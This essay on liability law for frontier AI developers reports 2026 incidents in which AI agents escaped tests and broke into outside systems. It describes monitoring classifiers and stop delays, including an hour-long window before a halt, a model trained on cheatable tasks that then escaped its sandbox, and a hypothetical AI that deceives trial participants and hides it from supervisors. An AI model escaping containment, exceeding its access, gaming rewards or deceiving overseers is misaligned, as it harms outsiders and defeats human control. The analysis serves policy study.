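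The most serious incidents of the summer also took place in testing. OpenAI's models escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records and found four cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a misconfiguration had left the tests connected to the internet, so Claude did not need to break out. The instructions had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. A firm therefore has to check that its access limits are both strong enough and switched on.

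### What the companies changed

Both companies restricted internet access. In August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that cybersecurity tests should run offline by default, and that someone should verify this before every test. After the October report, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all internal evaluations. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model got online. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says frontier training now runs without live internet access.

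Anthropic and OpenAI also expanded their monitoring. Anthropic built a classifier, a program that sorts a model's actions into acceptable and suspicious ones. It can block an escape attempt before it happens, end the task and alert a person. OpenAI had mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest, but extended monitoring to all tests and reinforcement learning that involve tools for models above a certain capability. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers.

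In the September incident that led to the pause, OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can now halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The models also stop if the system itself fails.

The 35 seconds begin only when someone decides to stop the job. Under the procedure OpenAI described in August, staff should get an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring detects suspicious activity. They then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the work if they can't. An agent could therefore run for an hour before the 35 seconds start. The Medicare breach took place between about four and five in the morning, so it might have ended before anyone stopped the agent. OpenAI's November safeguards include an automatic stop when a model in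 training gets online, which should be much faster. But an automatic stop is harder to design for an agent that needs the web for its task, as the Medicare agent apparently did.

The companies' logs were useful, but the discoveries came late. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of its four break-ins. In August it discovered that it had missed some transcripts, which contained the fourth break-in, from January. It then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. Without the logs, Anthropic might never have known about any of the break-ins, but even with them it took seven months to find the one from January.

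OpenAI has promised faster disclosure, with straightforward incidents made public within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Fried and Sabin note that complex cases involving third parties will generally take longer, so the public may wait longest to learn of cases in which an agent harmed an outsider. The outsider should hear sooner, because White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary committee and said the company now reports data security incidents immediately.

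### What made them change

In explaining these changes, neither company mentions a lawsuit or a fine as a reason. OpenAI says it slowed down because of the Hugging Face incident and because early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy. Starting in April, months before it knew of any of the break-ins, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy because it thought its exposure was growing faster than its defences. After reading OpenAI's disclosure, it began the search that uncovered the break-ins.

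Politicians and reporters added pressure. Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese expressed "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, according to Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data*. American lawmakers were calling for AI kill switches at the time of the September incident. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed another incident, in which its agents took over a German wiki, only after Reuters published the story.

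Fear of liability may have played some part, and we can't rule it out because companies don't usually publish their lawyers' advice. But the harm in the Medicare and Philadelphia cases was so small that any damages would probably have been trivial compared with the cost of pausing frontier training. These incidents are therefore good evidence that developers can improve control quickly, but they give little reason to think that liability makes them do it.

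### Harm before any sale

Consumer law mostly doesn't apply here, because the Medicare agent wasn't dealing with consumers. Even if the breach had happened in Europe, Services Australia could not have claimed compensation under the new product liability rules, because they cover only harm to individuals.

An agency could still sue in tort, and in California OpenAI could not use the agent's autonomy as a defence. But the agency would have to prove carelessness, and its main loss might be the time its staff spent investigating. It would also have to know whose agent was responsible. When a shop's agent makes a mistake, a customer might complain to the shop, but an internal agent has no customers, and the developer may have the only record of what it did.

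Some of the gravest risks arise before there is a product or a customer, because developers use their newest models internally before selling them and switch off some safeguards to find out what the models can do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* left room for such risks. It required safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level, and for models at the next level down it required them before deployment. On 7 August, seven weeks after the Medicare breach, OpenAI decided that Astra might be at the Critical level.

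Other laws fill part of the gap. To meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, OpenAI has published a governance framework that covers how it assesses and reduces risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. White quotes Australia's privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, as saying that AI companies "don't know the extent to which they are regulated already". She considers existing cybersecurity rules directly relevant to frontier developers.

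The Australian government plans a dedicated AI safety law for 2027. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to require developers, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. Such a duty would apply even if the developer had sold nothing.

### Whether lessons from small failures carry over

The best argument that these investments would help is that the repairs made in 2026 were fairly ordinary. Fried and Sabin report that many security experts thought basic cybersecurity controls could have prevented many of the incidents. Anthropic already ran classifiers that block hacking on its public models, but had reduced them for testing. A developer that has built such tools for its customers can adapt them for its own agents much faster than one starting from nothing. Anthropic adapted its new classifier from evaluations to training within weeks.

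Staff and habits would also help against more capable agents. A company that regularly deals with wrong refunds or leaked data has people who can read logs, restore a system and decide at short notice whether to switch something off. Its product engineers can move to security in an emergency, as Anthropic's did. It may also have practised notifying the people it has harmed, which neither developer did well in 2026.

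This argument works much better for model providers than for deployers. Most of the legal pressure so far has fallen on businesses like the clothing shop, which may learn to check refunds but doesn't have frontier models to contain. What the shop learns would help only if it told its provider, or if its demand for better controls led the provider to build tools and also use them internally.

The best argument that these investments would not carry over to more capable agents is that firms put their effort where losses are frequent. Even Anthropic, which worries a great deal about catastrophe, acknowledges that its security campaign overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other organisations. A firm guided by customers' claims would have had even less reason to examine them.

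Anthropic would also have had little reason to improve its training tasks, because no customer would have known to ask for that work. It froze changes to the tasks for about a month in the spring and flagged more than 10% of them for problems, such as being broken or rewarding cheating. To see what such tasks could do, it later trained a model on 80 that were open to cheating. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other organisations' systems, while Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly. The company thinks its work on training tasks is a major reason for the difference.

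Claims for small harms can justify only a little spending on monitoring. Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year on computing for agents that need monitoring. At OpenAI's estimate of 20%, monitoring would cost $20 million. If each break-in costs an outsider $500,000 and the developer always pays in full, monitoring has to prevent 40 break-ins a year to cover its cost. A developer that expects only a few would have a financial reason to pay for monitoring only if it was worried about something much worse than a claim from Services Australia.

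## Why liability weakens as the harm grows, and proposals to correct it

Suppose a developer worth $100 billion plans to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion. But the developer can't lose more than it has, so it expects to pay at most $1 billion, or 10% of the expected harm. A $2 billion precaution that halved the risk would save other people an expected $5 billion but save the developer at most $500 million, so the developer would lose money by taking it.

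The developer has even less reason to make a disaster smaller. Tighter limits on the model's access might cut the harm from $1 trillion to $200 billion without making the disaster less likely. That would save other people an expected $8 billion, but it would save the developer nothing because it would go bankrupt either way.

Small firms become judgment-proof first. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) notes that many companies selling AI legal services are young and have little money, so they probably ignore part of the harm they could do to clients. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks whether the developers of the most advanced models could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could, since each has net assets in the hundreds of billions.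 It is less certain that start-ups could, because much of their value lies in algorithms, reputation and staff who can leave. The leading start-ups have grown a great deal since Trout's mid-2025 figures, but a $1 trillion catastrophe would exceed the net assets of any of these companies.

### Other reasons a developer may not pay

Some disasters would leave nobody to sue, or no working court to sue in. Weil calls these harms, and those too expensive for any firm or insurer to cover, "practically non-compensable". In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he puts the limit of current insurance policies at around $10 billion. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so such a policy would cover about 1,000 deaths.

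Large lawsuits also take years. If a developer expects to pay damages ten years after a disaster and needs a 15% yearly return on its money, each dollar of damages costs it about 25 cents in today's money, unless interest on the award makes up the difference.

The claimants may also be unable to prove who caused the harm. In Arbel and colleagues' story about a household assistant, the agent that approved the illegal connection gave a version number that nobody recognises. Other causes are too indirect for a court to impose liability, even if everyone knows what happened. No court would hold Meta liable if, as Weil (2024) imagines in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Meta published a model, Chinese developers learned from it and started to catch up, and OpenAI then rushed out a system that hurt people.

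The effects of these problems multiply. If the $100 billion developer also expects a ten-year delay and a 50% chance that claimants will prove their case, its expected cost falls from $1 billion to $125 million, and its internalised share falls to 1.25%.

### What American law already covers

Developers already face legal risk. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024), in *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a report for the research organisation RAND, explain that developers have a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage their property. The duty covers how they build, test, store and release models.

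Courts give a lot of weight to industry practice. If most developers test their models for dangerous abilities and one doesn't, a jury can treat the omission as strong evidence of negligence. Safety-minded developers can therefore raise the legal standard for their competitors by publishing their methods and getting industry bodies to adopt them.

The law is less clear when a criminal misuses a model. Most American courts hold a defendant liable for carelessly enabling someone else's harmful act if the act was reasonably foreseeable. Developers openly discuss the risk of misuse and build safeguards against it, which makes misuse look foreseeable. But a kind of attack that has never happened may look less foreseeable, and states may disagree, as they do in gun cases. After a disaster that affected many states, a developer could face expensive lawsuits under different state laws and might settle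 before any verdict.

Weil expects negligence law to achieve less, because a claimant has to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. If nobody knows how to make a very capable system safe, the claimant may be unable to name one. As a partial solution, Ramakrishnan proposes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that juries be allowed to infer carelessness from a model's behaviour alone when that behaviour would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it. This would help the victims of IMDA's booking assistant, which hacked a cloud company to get its user into a fitness class, but it would not increase the assets a developer has available to pay damages.

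### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens, since they may be judgment-proof afterward, meaning unable to pay the full damages. Courts would award punitive damages when a developer causes a small harm that it can afford to compensate, and the case shows that it risked a much larger one.

His example is an AI system that has to recruit patients for a trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is $2 billion, so each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000 in compensation.

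Weil gives a general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. Each claimant's punitive award is

*N* × (*C*ₚ/*C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ/*E*ₐ).

*N* is the expected harm for which nobody could collect damages, here $2 billion. *C*ₚ is the claimant's own loss, and *C*ₜ is all the payable harm the developer should have expected. *E*ₚ measures how far precautions against this claimant's injury would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe. It is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve that risk, and 0.2 if they reduce the risk by only 10%. *E*ₐ is the average of *E*ₚ across all the payable harm.

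The last ratio gives more of the money to people harmed by the most revealing failures. Suppose the system deceived 50 of the participants (*E*ₚ = 1) and gave the other 50 the wrong dose because of an ordinary mistake (*E*ₚ = 0.2). Punitive damages would still total $2 billion, with about $33 million going to each deceived participant and about $7 million to each of the others.

Developers who expected such awards would have a reason to reduce hidden risks before anyone is hurt. Weil wants a developer with doubts about a model to consider waiting six months for better tools to inspect it. The rule could also make small incidents expensive. Services Australia's losses from the Medicare breach would justify only modest damages, but under Weil's rule a court could add far more if it found that the breach revealed a serious risk of catastrophe.

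The amounts depend heavily on how likely a near miss was. If the drug trial had only a 10% chance of going wrong in this visible way, a $2 billion award would give the developer an expected cost of $200 million, a tenth of the risk it took. The award would have to be $20 billion to make up for that. The formula allows for this because *C*ₜ is the harm the developer should have expected, but Weil suggests estimating *C*ₜ from the harm that actually happened, which would set the award too low. If the chance of a near miss was 1%, the award would have to be $200 billion, twice what our developer is worth, and the proposal is meant to solve the problem of developers being unable to pay for the harm they risk.

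### Objections to Weil's proposal

American courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which are harder to prove than negligence. Constitutional due process limits punitive awards, so courts are also reluctant to make them a large multiple of the ordinary award, but Weil's participants would get 200 times their losses. Weil knows of no precedent for basing an award on a disaster that didn't happen.

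Weil accepts that judges probably won't make these changes. Polinsky and Shavell argued decades ago that punitive damages should make up for the cases in which an injurer escapes liability, and courts haven't followed them. Weil therefore looks mainly to legislation. A state can drop the requirement of malice or recklessness by statute, and he thinks a clear warning to developers in the statute might resolve much of the constitutional concern, though nobody knows whether the Supreme Court would agree.

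The second objection is that courts can't estimate the risk. Weil would have experts test the model for particular ways it could cause a catastrophe. They might estimate a 20% chance that it could carry out a certain attack and a 1% chance that it would try if it could, which multiply to the 0.2% in his example. The court has to use the risk a reasonable developer would have estimated before the failure.

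He replies that regulators also have to estimate the risk when they decide how strict to be, and they have to do so before a failure has provided any evidence. He adds that juries don't have to be accurate each time, as long as their errors aren't biased in one direction. This is a fair answer to random errors, but experts disagree widely about catastrophic risk. If one expert says 0.02% and another says 2%, the award could be $200 million or $20 billion. An award that bankrupts the developer also can't offset one that was too low, because the developer pays only part of it.

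The third objection, that a catastrophe might come without warning, is the most serious, and Weil largely concedes it. His proposal works only if developers expect small failures that resemble large ones. He thinks these are likely, because a system may be too weak to succeed at something ambitious or may pursue a narrow goal without trying to avoid detection. The incidents of 2026 partly support him, because agents broke into other organisations' systems without causing a disaster, but they are weaker evidence about an agent capable enough to wait until it could succeed.

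Developers might also prevent the small failures and leave the large risk in place. Weil acknowledges in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that liability could encourage this, and relies on *E*ₚ to discourage it. But if a developer prevents all the small failures, nobody has a claim in which a court could apply the formula.

### Strict liability for developers

Someone who blasts with dynamite or keeps a tiger has to pay for the injuries that result, however careful they were. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil wants the law to treat the development of advanced AI the same way. Courts could do this by classifying that development as an abnormally dangerous activity, but he doubts they will without more persuasion.

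Strict liability would mainly change decisions that negligence law rarely examines, such as whether and when to release a model. It would also reward developers for inventing precautions, whereas negligence usually requires only established ones. It would do little about the judgment-proof problem, and might even be worse than negligence.

Ramakrishnan uses an example to show how negligence can encourage more care than strict liability. A developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in one of two ways. Each carries a 1% chance of disaster, but the harm would be $1 trillion with the careful release and $5 trillion with the more profitable one. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it chooses the profitable release. Under negligence, choosing the careful release might persuade a jury that the developer did nothing wrong, and it would then owe nothing.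 If a developer with $100 billion thought this would work half the time, the careful release would save it an expected $500 million.

Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, worries that strict liability might reduce accidents but still leave potential victims worse off, if it raises the cost of insuring them by more than the extra safety is worth.

Concern for innovation is also a reason to prefer negligence to strict liability. Much of the benefit of a new model goes to people who never pay its developer. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a freely available model for finding security flaws, which could help some attackers but help defenders more. Suppose a model brings society $10 billion of benefits and an expected $3 billion of harm, and its developer earns $2 billion. Releasing it is worth $7 billion to society, but under strict liability the developer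 would expect to lose $1 billion and so would not release it. A court applying negligence can take the wider benefits into account. Suppliers withdrew from the medical implant market in the 1990s, which suggests that the fear of losing useful products to liability is realistic.

Weil replies that if governments want more of these benefits, they should pay for them with grants, tax credits or prizes instead of letting developers impose risks on strangers. He also expects developers to respond by making their models safer. If a $500 million precaution cut the expected harm from $3 billion to $1 billion, the developer in the example would take the precaution and release the model at a profit of $500 million. Without liability, the developer would have no financial reason to take the precaution. The disagreement is therefore partly about how often cheap precautions exist and partly about whether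 governments can tell in advance which models deserve a subsidy.

### Compulsory insurance

Many American states make car owners buy liability insurance so that victims can collect. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, proposes the same for AI developers. They would need coverage before releasing a dangerous model, and his earlier proposal would also require it before training one. A developer that couldn't get affordable coverage would have to make the model safer or drop it.

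Mandatory insurance would matter most to small developers. A developer worth $1 billion with a 1% chance of causing $20 billion of harm can lose only the $1 billion, so its expected loss is $10 million and halving the risk saves it $5 million. If it has to insure the whole $20 billion, a premium that covers only the expected harm is $200 million, and halving the risk saves it $100 million, provided the insurer can verify the improvement. A developer worth $100 billion would have to pay the $20 billion anyway, so the requirement would change its choices much less.

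Insurers don't pay for harm beyond the policy limit, so compulsory insurance does little to prevent it. Weil agrees that extreme risks would hardly affect the premium. Weil therefore wants insurers to disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones, and wants public oversight of the risks the premium doesn't cover.

He still expects some protection against catastrophe, because stronger containment, closer monitoring and better security against model theft would reduce both small and large losses. He cites the break-in at Hugging Face, which resulted from weakened safeguards and failed containment. He is probably right about those precautions, but his argument applies less clearly to misalignment, which an insurer may be no better than a developer at detecting.

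Trout proposes requiring insurance only for catastrophes. Market pressure and ordinary policies already deal with many small losses, but existing policies almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure. Trout wants the law to lead the major developers to form a specialist insurer, preferably a mutual, which its policyholders own. An insurer owned by a single developer would not meet the requirement. Because the members of a mutual would share each other's losses, each would want the others to be careful. Trout works for an AI insurance company, but the company did not fund the research.

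Sceptics doubt that anyone can price such risks without past losses to learn from. Weil answers that insurers covered satellites before there was a record of satellite losses. AI insurers would have to charge more where the evidence is poor, which would give developers a reason to make their models easier to examine.

### The nuclear precedent

In 1957 the Price-Anderson Act made American nuclear operators buy insurance but limited their liability. After a serious accident, the operator of every licensed reactor has to contribute to the cost, whoever caused it. The public bears much of the risk beyond the limit.

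Weil doesn't want to copy the nuclear liability limit for AI. The limit helps ensure that victims are paid, but an operator has no reason to prevent harm beyond that amount. Strict safety regulation can fill that gap for nuclear power because engineers know how to make a reactor safe. Nobody can yet write equivalent rules for a very capable AI system.

He is more interested in the shared payments. Under a similar scheme called shared residual liability, described in Oxford Law Blogs (2025), leading AI developers would together pay for damage that one of them caused but couldn't cover. Suppose there are five developers worth $100 billion each and one causes $300 billion of harm. It pays $100 billion and the other four split the remaining $200 billion. If one of those four counts as twice as risky as the rest, it pays $80 billion and the other three pay $40 billion each.

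Each developer would then have a reason to watch its competitors and object to reckless releases. The scheme would raise the maximum victims could collect from $100 billion to $500 billion, which is still only half of a $1 trillion loss. The formula for riskiness might use a developer's computing power and AI revenue, which are easy to measure, but a developer would then lower its share by shrinking rather than by taking more care.

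A government could also promise to cover part of the largest losses, as the United States does for terrorism insurance up to $100 billion a year. This helps victims, but on its own it gives developers no reason to be careful and may weaken the reason they have. Trout suggests the government could charge developers a premium based on their risk, which would work like a tax on dangerous practices.

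### Shields, federal override and direct regulation

Other proposals would reduce developers' exposure to lawsuits. One is a shield that protects developers from claims if they meet an approved safety standard. Supporters say private experts can update standards faster than legislators. A shield also gives developers legal certainty. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey warn that unclear law can make some developers too cautious, while others ignore the risk.

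Weil thinks a liability shield would lead developers to do only what earns it. In most versions of the shield, developers would also choose and pay the organisation that certifies them, much as banks chose the agencies that rated their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. He contrasts this with Underwriters Laboratories, the American product tester, which fire insurers backed in 1894 because they had to pay when buildings burned.

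Another proposal is for Congress to override state liability rules. As Weil recounts, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier argues that fifty sets of rules would slow innovation and burden small developers most, and that it is too early to apply ordinary tort law while the norms of AI are still forming. A single national rule would be cheaper to follow. But if Congress removed state claims without replacing them, the share of harm that developers pay for would fall towards zero, even when they could easily pay.

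Direct regulation avoids the judgment-proof problem, because a regulator can require a precaution or refuse a licence before anyone is hurt. According to Weil, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) treats liability mainly as a way to fill gaps until such regulation exists. Ramakrishnan has since argued that liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new dangers, and that no change to the liability rules can fully fix this. He wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to make developers investigate.

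In an economic model by Chen and colleagues, making companies pay more than the actual harm in ordinary cases can stop them from giving AI too much autonomy. But in the same model, regulation can work better than any liability rule at encouraging research that specifically reduces extreme risks.

Regulation has its own difficulties. Lawfare gives the example of a rule requiring safety audits only above a certain model size, which would miss smaller models once they became equally dangerous. Political support has also been doubtful. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) asked 24 American experts to assess eleven kinds of measure. The experts were not very optimistic about any of them, but they favored voluntary standards and incentives for finding and disclosing risks. They rated mandatory audits and standards among the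 least promising. The experts answered in early 2025, before the break-ins of 2026.

### Bills in progress

The main American bill to widen liability is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced on 29 September 2025. According to PolicyRisk, it would let people sue a developer that designed its product carelessly, gave too little warning, broke an explicit promise about the product or sold it in a dangerous state. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* says that state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could also sue, and that the bill would cover harm that occurred before it became law. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the bill would override state law only where the two conflict.

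The bill would make claims easier to bring, but nothing in these descriptions would help victims collect more than a developer has. Senators Peter Welch and Angus King joined as cosponsors in March 2026. In June 2026, WTFVote's *AI LEAD Act* listed no action after the bill's referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced.

Weil describes several measures from 2026 that rely on private certifiers.

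| Measure | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (US House) | Make the largest developers hire licensed auditors that report to federal overseers | Introduced in July 2026 |
| California's SB 813 | Shield developers that meet a private body's accredited standards | Failed in 2026 |
| Connecticut's AI law | Let certified companies use their certificate in court, without full protection from claims | Enacted in spring 2026 as a pilot |

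Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea. The American Law Institute, which publishes statements of the law that judges often consult, has a project on civil liability for AI. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* lists Geistfeld and Ramakrishnan as the project's reporters, the scholars who draft its text. Both have criticised strict liability, so the project may well favour negligence.

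### What ordinary claims can build towards

Negligence, Ramakrishnan's rule for malfunctioning models and the AI LEAD Act all build on ordinary claims. Courts could develop them case by case, starting with lawsuits by injured consumers. A developer that lost such a case would learn what care the law expects it to take with its more capable models.

Weil's punitive damages also start with an ordinary claim, but few consumer cases would qualify. The customer with the $200 coat would probably get nothing extra. The shop can prevent the next false promise by adding the thirty-day rule to its agent's instructions, but that does not change the risk of catastrophe, so *E*ₚ is about zero. The people whose data IMDA's booking assistant exposed would have a much better case, because an agent that hacks a server to finish a small errand might do the same for a larger one, though they would probably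 still need a new statute.

Compulsory insurance, shared payments between developers, government cover and licensing need a separate regime. A legislature must define which developers it covers, and someone must enforce it. Licensing and similar regulation are the only measures among these that can require precautions against harm that nobody could pay for. They can also apply to a model that a developer uses only internally, before the model has any customers.
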